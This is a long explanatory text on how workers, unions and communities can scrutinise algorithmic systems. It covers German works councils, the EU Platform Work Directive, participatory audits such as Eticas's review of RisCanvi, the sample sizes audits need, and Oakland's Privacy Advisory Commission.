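Fewer than a tenth of eligible private workplaces in Germany have a works council, according to surveys by the Institute for Employment Research in the 2020s. Because large workplaces are more likely to have one, councils represent roughly two in five private-sector employees. Employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can set one up, and three of them can call the first meeting. Without a council, nobody can use the veto. An individual employee can still ask how the employer calculated her pay and discuss her performance assessment, but she can't stop the employer from using the software that produced the assessment.

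Job applicants don't vote for the council either, although it must approve recruitment guidelines and, in companies with more than 20 employees, consent to each hire. It could demand a bias test that would help applicants. But it can also refuse its consent to a permanent hire if the company has passed over an equally suitable employee on a fixed-term contract. That is reasonable protection for people who already work there, but it comes at the expense of outside applicants. A works council could have helped someone in Mobley's position, but he could not have made it do so.

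Customers are even further from having a veto. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a Bitkom survey in which 88% of German companies using AI used it in contact with customers, while only 14% used it in their personnel departments. Employees who work with a customer system may have a veto over it because the system records what they do. At the bank that refused Teresa a loan, for example, the council could stop the software from timing clerks as they process applications, but it would have no comparable power over how the software scored the applicants.

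Delivery riders who take their instructions from an app can have a council, but it may be in another city. In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled in a case about a food delivery company that divided its territory into hub cities, which had office staff, and remote cities, which had only riders. Hub staff approved holidays, revised shifts and decided on dismissals for riders in the remote cities, and communicated with them mostly through an app. Riders in several remote cities had elected their own councils, and the company challenged those councils in court.

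The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 28. Januar 2026* (2026) covers one of these councils. The court held that a delivery area can't have its own council unless someone there has at least some managerial authority. It reasoned that a council needs a manager to negotiate with, and that overlapping councils would compete with one another. It rejected the riders' argument that a shared interest should be enough, because employees' interests differ and change, which would make the boundaries of a workplace unstable. It sent the challenge to the election back to a lower court to determine whether the employee who filed it for the company had been authorised in time.

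The riders still have some representation. According to Eurofound's *Germany* (2026), a summary by the EU agency for working conditions, they count as part of the central operation or the nearest hub city. There they can vote for a council that deals with the people who make the decisions. The court had good reason for this, since a local council facing only an app would have nobody to bargain with. But riders in a small delivery area may be outvoted at the hub, and they have no council if the hub hasn't elected one. Self-employed riders aren't employees under the Act, so they can't vote. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers rights to information, but not this veto.

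The court left any change in the definition of a workplace to parliament. heise online's *Federal Labor Court* reports that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, had already asked for such a change the previous July. The chamber feared that companies could use digital management to keep their workers from forming councils.

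## What can workers examine where they have no veto?

In most of the EU, riders can't veto the app that manages them, even if they have a works council. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), gives them weaker rights, mostly about information. The directive covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or help make decisions about them. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). A directive sets out what national laws must achieve, so workers get these rights mainly through their own country's law.

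### A suspended courier

Suppose Marta delivers meals for a platform that employs 400 couriers in her country, where the directive has become law. The platform suspends her account. Its software recommends suspending anyone who delivers more than 10% of a month's orders late, and Marta was late with 24 of 200, or 12%.

She should already have known the rule, because the platform had to tell her by her first working day what its systems monitor, which decisions they help make, how much weight the main factors carry and what can get her suspended. It must also tell her about changes that affect her working conditions before it makes them, and give her a more detailed account if she asks.

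The software may recommend the suspension, but a person must make the decision. The platform must give Marta written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and name someone she can discuss them with. She or her representative can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer in writing. If she can show that a restaurant handed over eight of the late orders after they were due, her own late deliveries fall to 16 of 200, or 8%, and the platform had no reason to suspend her.

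If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must reverse it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. It must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if appropriate by changing the system or ending its use. That goes beyond Teresa's rights against the bank, which could correct her case without fixing the fault.

However, the platform's deadline for answering Marta can fall after its deadline for correcting the decision. It has two weeks from the decision to correct it and two weeks from her request to answer her. If she asks on the tenth day, the answer is due on day 24, ten days after the deadline for the correction.

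A review like this could help many people. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared, which is about one in seven of everyone surveyed. Conditions in the EU may differ, but the figures suggest that wrongful suspensions are common enough to justify a quick way of reversing them.

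The weakness is that the platform reviews its own decision. Wray (2026), in *The Platform Work Directive*, a guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, gives the example of someone wrongly suspended for three days, who might spend more on going to court than they lost in pay. He recommends that national laws add an independent body to settle such disputes.

*Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) points out that even this right to a review excludes freelancers who count as business users under an older EU regulation, which has its own rules on rankings and complaints. Wang also describes freelancers whose invitations from clients gradually stop, without any single decision they could challenge. According to the directive's preamble, the lack of a decision can count as a decision, so a courier who stops getting orders could ask for a review. But she might not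 be able to tell whether the platform had lowered her ranking or customers were ordering less.

### What her representatives can demand

Marta's representatives may be a trade union or people the couriers elect. Before the platform uses a system, it must give them a detailed account of it. The platform must also consult them on decisions likely to introduce a system or change one substantially, but it can still go ahead over their objections.

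The representatives can choose an expert to help them examine the plan if they need one. The platform pays if it has more than 250 workers in that country and the cost is proportionate, so Marta's platform would have to pay. But the directive generally uses "worker" for someone with an employment relationship, so a platform with 100 employees and 5,000 self-employed couriers could argue that it is below the limit. To make such arguments harder, the directive presumes that people are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise.

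The right to an expert applies only to consultation. Marta can't use it to contest her suspension, and her representatives can't use it for the regular evaluation, the part of the directive that most resembles an audit. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated systems' decisions affect people, including whether they are treated equally, and it must involve the workers' representatives. The staff who carry out the evaluation must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing their job. If they find a high risk of discrimination, the platform must act on it.

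The directive doesn't say what involving the representatives means or how many decisions the platform must examine. According to Wray, a European Commission expert group suggested using a representative sample. A sample could be large enough to reveal wrongful suspensions but, like the pooled files from Calder, too small to show whether they affected one group more than others. The representatives can ask for a larger sample, but the platform runs the evaluation.

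| | Marta herself | Representatives of employed couriers | Representatives of self-employed couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system works | Summary, with details on request | Details before the platform uses it | The same, for data protection purposes |
| A suspension | Written reasons and a review | Can request the review for her | The same, for data protection purposes |
| The two-yearly evaluation | Results on request | Take part and receive the results | Receive the results, for data protection purposes |
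| A major change to the system | Notice, if it affects her work | Consultation, with an expert if necessary | Information, for data protection purposes |
| Stopping the system | No | No | No |

A few practices are illegal whatever the representatives think. A platform may not use these systems to process data about couriers' emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether they will join a union or go on strike. To stop anything else, representatives need a court, a regulator, a stronger national law or a strike.

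### After the deadline

All but four EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to put the directive into national law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, Stawiska's (2026) report for EUobserver. Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. But Lithuania's changes start only in January, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden already comply with parts of the directive, while eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by 1 December.

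An EU directive binds governments, not companies, so a courier in Berlin can't yet enforce this one against a private platform. German courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. If the delay costs her money, she may also be able to sue the German state, though that would be slow. The CJEU can fine countries that implement directives late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over one on whistleblowers, but she would get no money from such a fine.

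In the meantime, data protection law is more useful, as the Uber and Ola drivers showed. Wray suggests that couriers request all their performance evaluations for the past six months and ask how these affect their pay and the work they get. Regulators can also act under existing law. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. But data protection law doesn't require a platform to consult a union before changing the software, or to pay for the union's expert.

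Even the new laws may not change much. Bolt and Wolt, two large platforms, expected no serious changes from Estonia's bill, according to Деловые ведомости's *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026). They may have already met most of its requirements or expected them to be easy to meet.

Subcontracting is another obstacle. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) calls it a structural problem in German food delivery. If a small firm hires Marta and rents out her labour to the platform, her employer may know nothing about the software that suspended her. The directive requires equal protection for subcontracted couriers. Wray argues that national laws must therefore oblige the platform and the subcontractor to cooperate, while Bronowicka and Kocher favour making platforms employ their couriers directly.

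### Spain's duty to inform

Since 2021, Spain has required companies to tell works councils the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or people's chances of getting and keeping a job. The government introduced the requirement after reaching an agreement with the main unions and employers' associations. It isn't limited to platforms, so it would cover Teresa's cleaning company, which the EU directive doesn't cover. The broader coverage matters because 79% of European firms in a 2025 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used software to manage staff in some way, as Wray reports.

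Companies can comply with such a duty without revealing much. A company might say only that its software "considers punctuality and customer satisfaction", which would give the council almost nothing to check. The Spanish union CCOO wants companies to disclose every variable an algorithm uses, the weight of each, and the rules for combining them.

The duty also works only if there is a works council to inform, and a platform that says it has no employees can also say it has no council. The same reform presumed that delivery riders were employees, partly because companies had long treated them as self-employed. Spain's Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that riders for the delivery company Glovo were employees, and Simet and Bacciarelli report that the authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines.

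A council can sometimes find a fault in the rules just by knowing them. If the software marks Marta down for every missed shift, whatever the reason, her council can see that it penalises people for being ill. But the council would need the platform's records to find out whether the platform suspends migrants more often than other workers.

### Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna

In 2020, an Italian court found a fault in the delivery company Deliveroo's rules for booking shifts. Riders booked the following week's shifts on Mondays, in groups that started at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00. Those with the best scores for reliability and for working at busy times chose first. A rider who missed a booked shift, or cancelled it too late, lost reliability points.

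Suppose Marta books ten shifts there and misses one because she is on strike. Her reliability falls from 100% to 90%, which moves her from the first group to the second, and by 15:00 the best evening shifts are gone. A rider who oversleeps and misses a shift drops by the same amount. Deliveroo could say it treated both riders alike.

Three unions from the CGIL confederation sued Deliveroo, and the court in Bologna held that treating absences for strikes or illness the same as other absences was indirect discrimination. People have a right to strike, and a rule that makes strikers lose access to work penalises them for using it. The same reasoning applied to riders who were ill. Deliveroo already made exceptions for a few causes, such as a technical fault in the app, so it could have made others.

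The unions won without seeing the code. Deliveroo had not shown the court exactly how the algorithm worked, which counted against it because Italian discrimination law shifts part of the burden of proof to the defendant. In Mobley's case against Workday, by contrast, the missing data has mostly hurt the applicants. The Italian unions could also sue on behalf of riders in general, without finding a rider who could prove how many shifts they had lost because of the ranking.

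The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publicise the judgment. However, Deliveroo had stopped using the booking system shortly before the ruling, and winning the case didn't entitle the unions to examine whatever replaced it. Unions obtained that kind of access in 2023, when courts in Palermo and Turin ordered Glovo's Italian subsidiary to give them information about its algorithms under a 2022 disclosure law.

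### What the screenwriters won

Unions can also bargain for limits on AI that no law requires. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, and AI was one of the main issues. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a studio may not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work, or as source material that would reduce a writer's pay or credit. It can't require writers to use AI, and it must tell them if any material it gives them is AI-generated.

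The writers' union reserved the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts was illegal, but it did not win a ban on the practice. Studios also remained free to use AI for many other purposes, so the agreement put conditions on AI without giving the union a veto.

Its protection covers only work under the union's contract, so it doesn't help a novelist or a studio's accountants. It also expired on 1 May 2026, so the union had to negotiate a successor, whereas the rights in the Platform Work Directive have no expiry date.

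The writers could win these terms because they could stop the studios from making new scripted programmes, and in July 2023 the actors went on strike too. Couriers have some of the same power, since a platform can't deliver meals without them. But a platform may replace striking couriers within days, and they may not be able to afford 148 days without pay. Benefit claimants like Teresa have no labour to withhold from Calder.

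### Relying on the platform's own description

Here, control of information is the most serious of the six routes to capture. Most of what Marta's representatives know about how the software works comes from the platform. Wray warns that replies to data requests may be incomplete or incomprehensible, and that companies can invoke trade secrets under the directive much as they do under the GDPR.

Couriers can test a platform's description of how it assigns orders against the offers they receive. Suppose the platform says it offers orders first to the courier with the highest score, which is based 60% on punctuality and 40% on accepting orders. Marta scores 90 for punctuality and 60 for acceptance, which gives her 78. Jonas scores 75 and 80, which gives him 77, so Marta should get the first offer when both are waiting outside the same restaurant. If Jonas keeps getting it instead, the description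 may be wrong. The real weights could be the other way round, for example, which would give Marta 72 and Jonas 78.

Comparing one pair of couriers would prove little, since Jonas might have a faster bicycle. But the directive entitles couriers to take their data, including ratings, with them and have the platform send it directly to someone else, such as their union. With data from hundreds of couriers, the union could check whether the stated weights predict who gets the orders. The union would still depend on the platform for the scores. In a lawsuit, a judge can order the platform to disclose other relevant evidence, even if it is confidential.

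The platform also partly controls the agenda, because it judges first whether a change is substantial enough to require consultation. It could lower the share of late deliveries it tolerates from 15% to 10% in five monthly steps and call each one minor. The representatives would have to track all five steps to show that together they amounted to a substantial change.

Money is less of a problem than in New York or Gujarat, since the representatives choose the expert even when the platform pays. The platform can still argue that the fee is disproportionate, and a country may limit how often the representatives can ask for an expert.

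Workers' personal dependence on the platform is harder to deal with. Platform drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A worker that worried about ratings may not want to be the union's representative. The directive forbids platforms to retaliate, and if a courier can show facts that suggest the platform dismissed her for using her rights, the platform generally has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also requires a channel where couriers can talk to each other and to their representatives without the platform listening. These protections should work reasonably well against an open dismissal, but they are less likely to help a representative who gets fewer orders than before, because she would first have to show that the drop wasn't just due to a quiet month.

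## Can the people a system acts on audit it themselves?

Marta's union can compare the orders couriers receive with the platform's account of how it assigns them. This is a small participatory audit, since the couriers help gather the evidence. Benefit claimants, prisoners and bank customers can attempt one too, because it doesn't require a union or an employer.

### How claimants might audit Calder's model

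In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum set out a nine-step procedure that communities and technical experts can follow together. All three belong to the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms. Suppose again that Calder is in the EU, and that an association of claimants there follows the procedure with a statistician's help.

The association first has to choose a system to audit. Its members complain most about late first payments, and the city's public register shows that a model selects applications for investigation. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues also advise checking early whether an auditor could get any evidence. A less harmful system that leaves records may be a better choice than a very harmful one that leaves none.

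Next, the members define the harm. Calder tracks overpayments, but Teresa and the others care about weeks without money, and they suspect that single parents wait more often. To test this, the statistician asks whether, among people whose applications were correct, the model flagged single parents more often than everyone else. The association should choose its question before it sees any results, because if it compared 20 groups at random, it should expect about one "significant" difference by chance, even from a fair model.

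How the association gathers evidence depends on the system. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues describe seven methods, and several that work well on an app don't work on a benefits office's system.

| Method | How it works | Could claimants use it on Calder's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing | People donate their own records | Yes, through access requests |
| Ethnography | Auditors interview and observe people who deal with the system | Yes |
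| Comparing outputs | Auditors compare predictions with what later happened | Only with the results of investigations |
| Experimental users | Real people follow a script while auditors record the response | No, since a scripted application would be a false claim |
| Sock puppets | Auditors invent users | No, for the same reason |
| Scraping | A program sends many queries to a website | No, since the model has no public page |
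| Code review | Auditors read the code and training data | Only if the city discloses them |

The association therefore interviews claimants and pools their files. Each person gives written consent, and the statistician removes names and replaces exact details with ranges. During testing, members can explain oddities that the statistician would misread, such as a listed address where the claimant was only sleeping on a sister's sofa.

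Before publishing, the association would be wise to show Calder the draft so the city can correct factual errors. The association then demands a change, for example that the city pay the first instalment while it investigates, but the procedure does not require Calder to agree. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend planning the demand at the start, because a lawsuit may need different evidence from a campaign.

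### With or without the deployer's consent

A deployer can invite people to audit its system, and researchers have built tools to help. The University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* describes a workbench that organisations can use to run participatory audits of their own applications. In an uninvited audit, often called an adversarial audit, the auditors choose their own questions but work without the deployer's help.

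Eticas audited RisCanvi, the tool that estimates reoffending risk in Catalan prisons, without the authorities' cooperation. It worked with Irídia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, which identified whom to interview, won their trust and helped conduct the interviews. According to Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, prisoners knew little about the tool or their own risk level, and staff changed its results in fewer than 5% of cases. Prison workers told the auditors that they didn't feel able to contradict the tool, so the low percentage doesn't necessarily mean that staff usually agreed with it.

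The statistical half of the audit is weaker. Desmarais (2024) reports in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* that Eticas had public data on 3,600 prisoners released in 2015. The audit also gives a figure of 7,713, which is roughly how many people the tool affected as of 2022, not how many the auditors tested. Data on released prisoners leave out anyone a high score helped keep in prison. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who developed RisCanvi with a team at the University of Barcelona, replied that the tool had changed substantially since 2015. This is a fair objection to the statistics, though not to the interviews.

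Another firm, Dribia, got the justice ministry's data for 2015 to 2020. It found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. But it also found that RisCanvi did not capture how likely prisoners under 30 were to reoffend if they had been violent in prison, and that it underestimated the risk of self-harm among women and young people. Dribia's data were better suited to measuring bias, but Eticas learned that prisoners hardly knew the tool existed, which the ministry's data would not have shown.

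It isn't clear that either audit changed anything. Dribia recommended replacing the tool or at least evaluating the current models. The Catalan justice department didn't answer Desmarais's questions. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues described the Eticas audit in early 2025 and mentioned no change to RisCanvi.

### Auditing ride-hailing apps

The Eticas foundation's *Adversarial Audit of ride hailing platforms* (2024) examined Uber, Cabify and Bolt in Spain. One of the foundation's partners was Taxi Project 2.0, which campaigns for better conditions for taxi workers. According to Vink's *Collusion and discriminatory practices by urban transportation platforms* (2023), the auditors found that the three companies' prices were correlated, which could point to price-fixing through algorithms. But rivals' prices also rise together when rain increases demand, so a correlation doesn't prove collusion.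 The taxi trade also had an interest in a damaging result because it competes with these apps. In June 2023, Taxi Project was preparing a submission to Spain's competition authority.

Eticas then began to study whether ride-hailing apps give Roma neighbourhoods worse service or higher prices. Official records of where Roma people live are poor, partly because many live in informal settlements and distrust government censuses. The auditors got the locations from Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a Roma organisation that had spent years collecting its own data. This is good evidence that communities can know things auditors couldn't find out alone. But the audit was unfinished in January 2025, and the list of published audits in Eticas' *Community-Led AI Audits* has no separate report on it.

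Such an audit has to compare similar neighbourhoods. If an app had no car for 30% of requests from Roma settlements and 10% of requests from the city centre, distance could explain the gap, since many settlements are on the edge of town. The auditors would have to compare the settlements with other neighbourhoods equally far out. Even if a gap remained, drivers might be responsible instead of the software. In *Disabled and Romani passengers face similar levels of discrimination*, Simonovits, Kurdi and Simonovits sent 1,005 ride requests to drivers on a Hungarian carpooling platform, varying whether the passenger was Roma, disabled or neither. They found widespread discrimination against both groups. Discrimination by drivers harms passengers too, but correcting an algorithm wouldn't stop it.

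The most encouraging claim about results comes from the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of gender-based violence. On Eticas's website, the foundation says its work with the auditors contributed to an updated version of VioGén, the system Spanish police use to assess the danger to victims. That may be right, but the foundation was a partner in the work, and the police had other reasons to update the system.

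### What people without AI expertise notice

Four recent projects give a better idea of what participants themselves can contribute. For *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston (2026) ran workshops with 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents who had no AI expertise. The participants examined SPARRA, which NHS Scotland uses to predict who is likely to need hospital treatment in the next year, and SAM, a prototype that analyses young children's speech to help psychologists understand the children's bonds with their caregivers.

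The participants readily identified possible harms, including some missing from researchers' existing lists. They found it much harder to say how to measure those harms, although prompts and examples helped, according to the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026). They also wanted to record benefits and felt constrained by having to mark each aspect of a system as a pass or a fail.

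Their difficulty with measurement is understandable, because the choice of measure can change the result. Calder's model wrongly flags 21% of single parents whose applications are correct and 5% of everyone else whose applications are correct. The association could instead ask how many of the flagged applications contained serious errors. If the model catches two-thirds of serious errors in both groups, that is 400 of 440 for single parents (91%) and 400 of 560 for everyone else (71%). The city would probably prefer to publish the second pair of figures. Teresa needs someone to explain the difference between the two measures before she can object.

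Participants may also need to understand how developers build a system. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop at a 2025 conference, where 16 queer people with technical backgrounds in AI worked in groups on four scenarios, including a mental health chatbot for queer teenagers and a system that removes sexually explicit images. In all four, they traced harms to early decisions about which problem to solve and what data to collect. The group discussing images, for example, wanted to know who had defined "sexually explicit".

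If harms start that early, an audit after launch comes late. But Pranav and colleagues point out that the groups used the same worksheets, which may have led them to similar answers. They also didn't compare the groups' findings with an expert audit, so they can't show that the participants found anything experts would have missed.

Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, asked 22 public school educators in Hawai'i to design auditing tools. The participants didn't audit a system themselves. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a ChatGPT answer about Captain Cook that said tensions with Hawaiians grew but left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief. A fact-checker could approve every sentence of such an answer. The educators wanted a tool that traced a source's genealogy, meaning where its knowledge came from, because genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice.

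In the fourth project, *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 people at a British university to examine search results. The participants compared a simple keyword search with a more sophisticated AI ranking model, and also examined deliberately manipulated results. When the system seemed competent, they trusted it more and missed manipulations. Caseworkers who defer to a model have a similar problem, so replacing them with members of the public wouldn't remove automation bias.

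Participants in Rezk and colleagues' study wanted to see the whole process, including the documents the system searched and how it ranked them, and to have some recourse if it went wrong. They could judge the results they were shown, but those results left out most of the information they needed.

### What data does an auditor need?

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested what happens when auditors get less data than they need. They simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. The auditor tried to measure disparities between groups from one of three kinds of data: totals for each group, individual records that included the model's outputs, or individual records without them.

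A summary, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), reports that group totals can give accurate measures of fairness even after differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to protect individuals. Complete individual records also worked well, but when privacy measures made them incomplete, auditors were more likely to underestimate a disparity. Synthetic data, which imitate real records without belonging to real people, tended to hide disparities.

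Totals cover only the groups that someone chose to count. If Calder published its error rates by age and sex, nobody could use them to check the error rate for single parents, so the association would need a say in which totals the city calculated. Noise can also obscure the figures for small groups. Adding or subtracting up to five people barely affects a count of 400, but it could turn a count of six into one or eleven.

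For this reason, Zaccour and colleagues recommend publishing totals and giving auditors controlled access to the real records, for example through a secure system where they can run their analysis without taking copies. That would also meet Calder's reasonable objection that it can't give claimants' bank statements to strangers. At present, though, the organisation under audit mostly sets the terms, and Zaccour and colleagues warn that it can release poor data, claim to have cooperated and hide its disparities.

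### How many people are enough?

Even perfect records may be too few to show whether a system treats groups differently. Suppose a bank refuses 10% of loan applicants from one group and 15% from another. An auditor who checks only a handful of applications could easily miss the gap or find one that is due to chance. Auditors commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none (the 5% significance level).

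The number of people they need in each group, n, is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For rates of 10% and 15%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 people in each group and 1,360 altogether. The number of people needed falls quickly as the gap between the rates grows.

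| Refusal rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 12% | About 3,830 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 30% | About 60 |

About 70 single parents and 70 other people, all with correct applications, would be enough to detect the gap in Calder's model because it is so large. Most of the bank's customers would need a larger audit. An audit with 100 people from each group would miss the difference between rates of 10% and 15% about four times in five, and the bank could then announce that its own customers had looked for discrimination and found none.

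Suppose the smaller group is a migrant community with only 150 loan applicants a year. If all 150 joined the audit and were compared with 150 other applicants, the chance of detecting the gap would be about 26%. A regulator or court could compel the bank to hand over its records on everyone else, which would raise the chance to about 40%. The auditor would still need about 400 applicants from the community to reach 80%, no matter how large the comparison group was.

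So a small community needs to pool data across years or towns, as well as have a way to compel the bank to release it. Three years of the bank's records would contain about 450 applicants from the community, which is enough if the bank didn't change its model during that time. Communities in several towns could also combine their cases. They could get the data through individual access requests, as the Uber drivers did, but hundreds of people would have to take part. A single order to the bank would cover all the applicants, including those who had never heard of the audit.

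### Volunteers, unpaid work and unanswered findings

A larger audit doesn't correct for bias in who volunteers. Suppose Calder's model flags 10% of single parents and 10% of everyone else, so there is no gap. The association advertises for single parents who have had trouble with the benefits office. Among single parents, 20% of those the model flagged volunteer, compared with 10% of those it didn't flag. From 1,000 single parents, the association gets 20 people the model flagged and 90 it didn't, so the model appears to flag 18% of single parents. Among other volunteers, the figure is still 10%. Recruiting more volunteers the same way would make the association more confident that the gap is real.

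Zaccour and colleagues argue that people should take a disparity seriously even if the auditor had imperfect data. That is right when a deployer has supplied incomplete records, which tend to hide disparities, but it is less convincing when volunteers selected themselves. The best solution is to let volunteers choose the questions and then measure the rates from complete records. Where that is impossible, an organisation that people already trust can at least recruit more than just the most motivated people. For example, a Spanish charity for people with Down syndrome recruited the participants for Eticas's audit of Azul, a Zurich Insurance system that uses a webcam image to help price life insurance.

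Another objection is that participatory audits get people to do the deployer's work for nothing. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes critics' concern that communities can end up supplying data or legitimacy without any real influence, which they call "validation theater". In the 131 participatory AI projects the paper maps, people mostly take part in defining problems, evaluation and governance, and less often in building the models. The paper includes only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so these projects probably give participants more influence than average.

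Paying people would answer only half of the objection, because payment doesn't give them influence over the result. Rezk and colleagues gave each participant £40, or £840 altogether. At that rate, paying the 1,360 people in the loan audit would cost £54,400, though donating a file takes less time than attending a workshop. This cost is another reason to compel the bank to provide its records and to pay a few dozen people to decide what to look for.

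The hardest objection to answer is that audits often change nothing. RisCanvi is still the best-documented case, and the only evidence of an effect on VioGén is a partner's claim. Defenders can reply that an audit provides evidence that somebody else has to use. Deliveroo's riders in Bologna won because unions could take the company to court. An association with the same evidence but no right to sue would depend on a sympathetic newspaper or regulator. A right to audit would therefore achieve more, without giving the association a veto, if it included a deadline for the deployer to respond and a tribunal that could order a remedy.

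### Can the deployer capture the auditors?

Invited and independent audits can be captured at different points. In the table, "independent" means that the deployer neither commissions nor pays for the audit.

| Route | Invited audit | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | The deployer can invite friendly people | The organiser chooses, and may favour its allies |
| Money | The deployer pays | Grants and donations pay, possibly from a rival |
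| Control of information | The deployer grants access but selects the data | The deployer can refuse access altogether |
| Control of the agenda | The deployer sets the questions and the date | The auditors do, within what their funder supports |
| Personal dependence or reward | Participants may hope for another invitation | Participants may fear losing a service or a job |
| Exhaustion | The deployer can ignore the recommendations | The deployer can also delay access and threaten to sue |

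An invited audit has most of the weaknesses of the bias audits that New York employers pay for, but participants who experience the system may raise awkward questions that a consultant would leave out. Calder could prevent this by inviting only people who had never had a payment delayed, or by asking only whether its letters were clear. Both would be harder to do if the association chose the participants and they could publish their findings without permission.

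Independent auditors need money from someone other than the body they audit. The EU funded Eticas's audit guide through a project called DIVERSIFAIR, according to Women in AI's *Empowering Communities to Audit AI* (2025). The RisCanvi audit was part of the same project, according to Women in AI's *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit*, so Catalonia's prison service couldn't punish the auditors by cutting their fee. But such grants run out, and people may still be subject to the system after the auditors have moved on.

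A large company can also make an independent audit too risky to continue. Zaccour and colleagues cite AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit that stopped investigating Instagram's algorithms under pressure from Meta. The volunteers who had donated their data could do nothing about it. A legal right of access would have protected the project better than more volunteers or a larger grant.

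## Do community boards control the systems they review?

A community board, unlike a grant-funded audit, can keep reviewing technology for as long as a city uses it. Oakland, California, has one of the strongest such boards, but that board can only advise.

### How Oakland got its commission

In 2013 Oakland was quietly planning the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance network that would have combined more than 700 cameras, some in schools and public housing, with facial recognition, licence plate readers and gunshot detectors. In *How the Fight to Stop Oakland's Domain Awareness Center Laid the Groundwork*, the campaigner Brian Hofer (2016) recalls being stunned that June by Edward Snowden's leaks about US mass surveillance, before he knew of Oakland's plans. After protests, the city council limited the project to the port and airport. In January 2016 the council created a permanent nine-member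 Privacy Advisory Commission, according to The Oaklandside, a local news site.

Elected officials appoint the members of Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission. *Creation of a Privacy Advisory Commission* (DeVries, 2015), a city staff report, proposed that the mayor appoint all nine members and the council approve them. The commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) for September lists one seat for each of the seven council districts, one for the council's at-large member and one for the mayor, with two seats vacant. When the mayor put forward two new members in July 2026, a commenter on the City of Oakland's *Appointments To Privacy Advisory Commission* page objected that both worked for the same company, one in a leadership role over the other.

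The members are volunteers, and most have worked in privacy or technology. In 2021 they included a manager at Facebook and a former chief technology officer of San Francisco.

The commission's influence comes mainly from an ordinance that the council passed in 2018. If the police want a new drone, they must first write a policy on how they will use it. The commission reviews the policy in public and makes a recommendation. Before approving the drone, the council must consider that recommendation, and it must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. The police must then report every year on how they used it. If the city breaks these rules, anyone can sue.

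This arrangement is placation on Arnstein's ladder, since residents sit on a board but officials decide. It is stronger than most placation because residents can sue to enforce the procedure, though they can't dictate the result.

### Stingrays, immigration raids and facial recognition

At the commission's second meeting, in 2016, a deputy police chief explained publicly for the first time how officers used Stingrays, devices that imitate a phone mast to locate nearby phones. The police had been using them since 2006. The commission drafted a policy requiring a warrant and a yearly report, and the council adopted it. The commission also looked into the police's role in a 2017 raid by ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, and uncovered a little-known agreement between the police and ICE, which the council later ended.

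In 2019 Hofer, by then the commission's chair, and fellow member Heather Patterson proposed banning city departments from using facial recognition (CityLab, 2019). The council agreed, and Oakland became the third American city with such a ban. San Francisco was considering its own ban at the same time, so the council might have acted without the commission. The Stingray policy is better evidence of the commission's influence, because nobody outside the police had been able to ask for it.

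The commission's votes were almost always unanimous in its first four years, with one "no" vote and three abstentions, according to Media Alliance's *What Cities Can Learn from the Nation’s Only Privacy Commission*. Hofer said he would resign as chair if he ever had to send the council a 5–4 vote. Unanimous advice is harder for a council to dismiss, but members who want to avoid a split may weaken their advice until everyone can accept it. Outsiders can't tell how often that happened.

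### The missing audits

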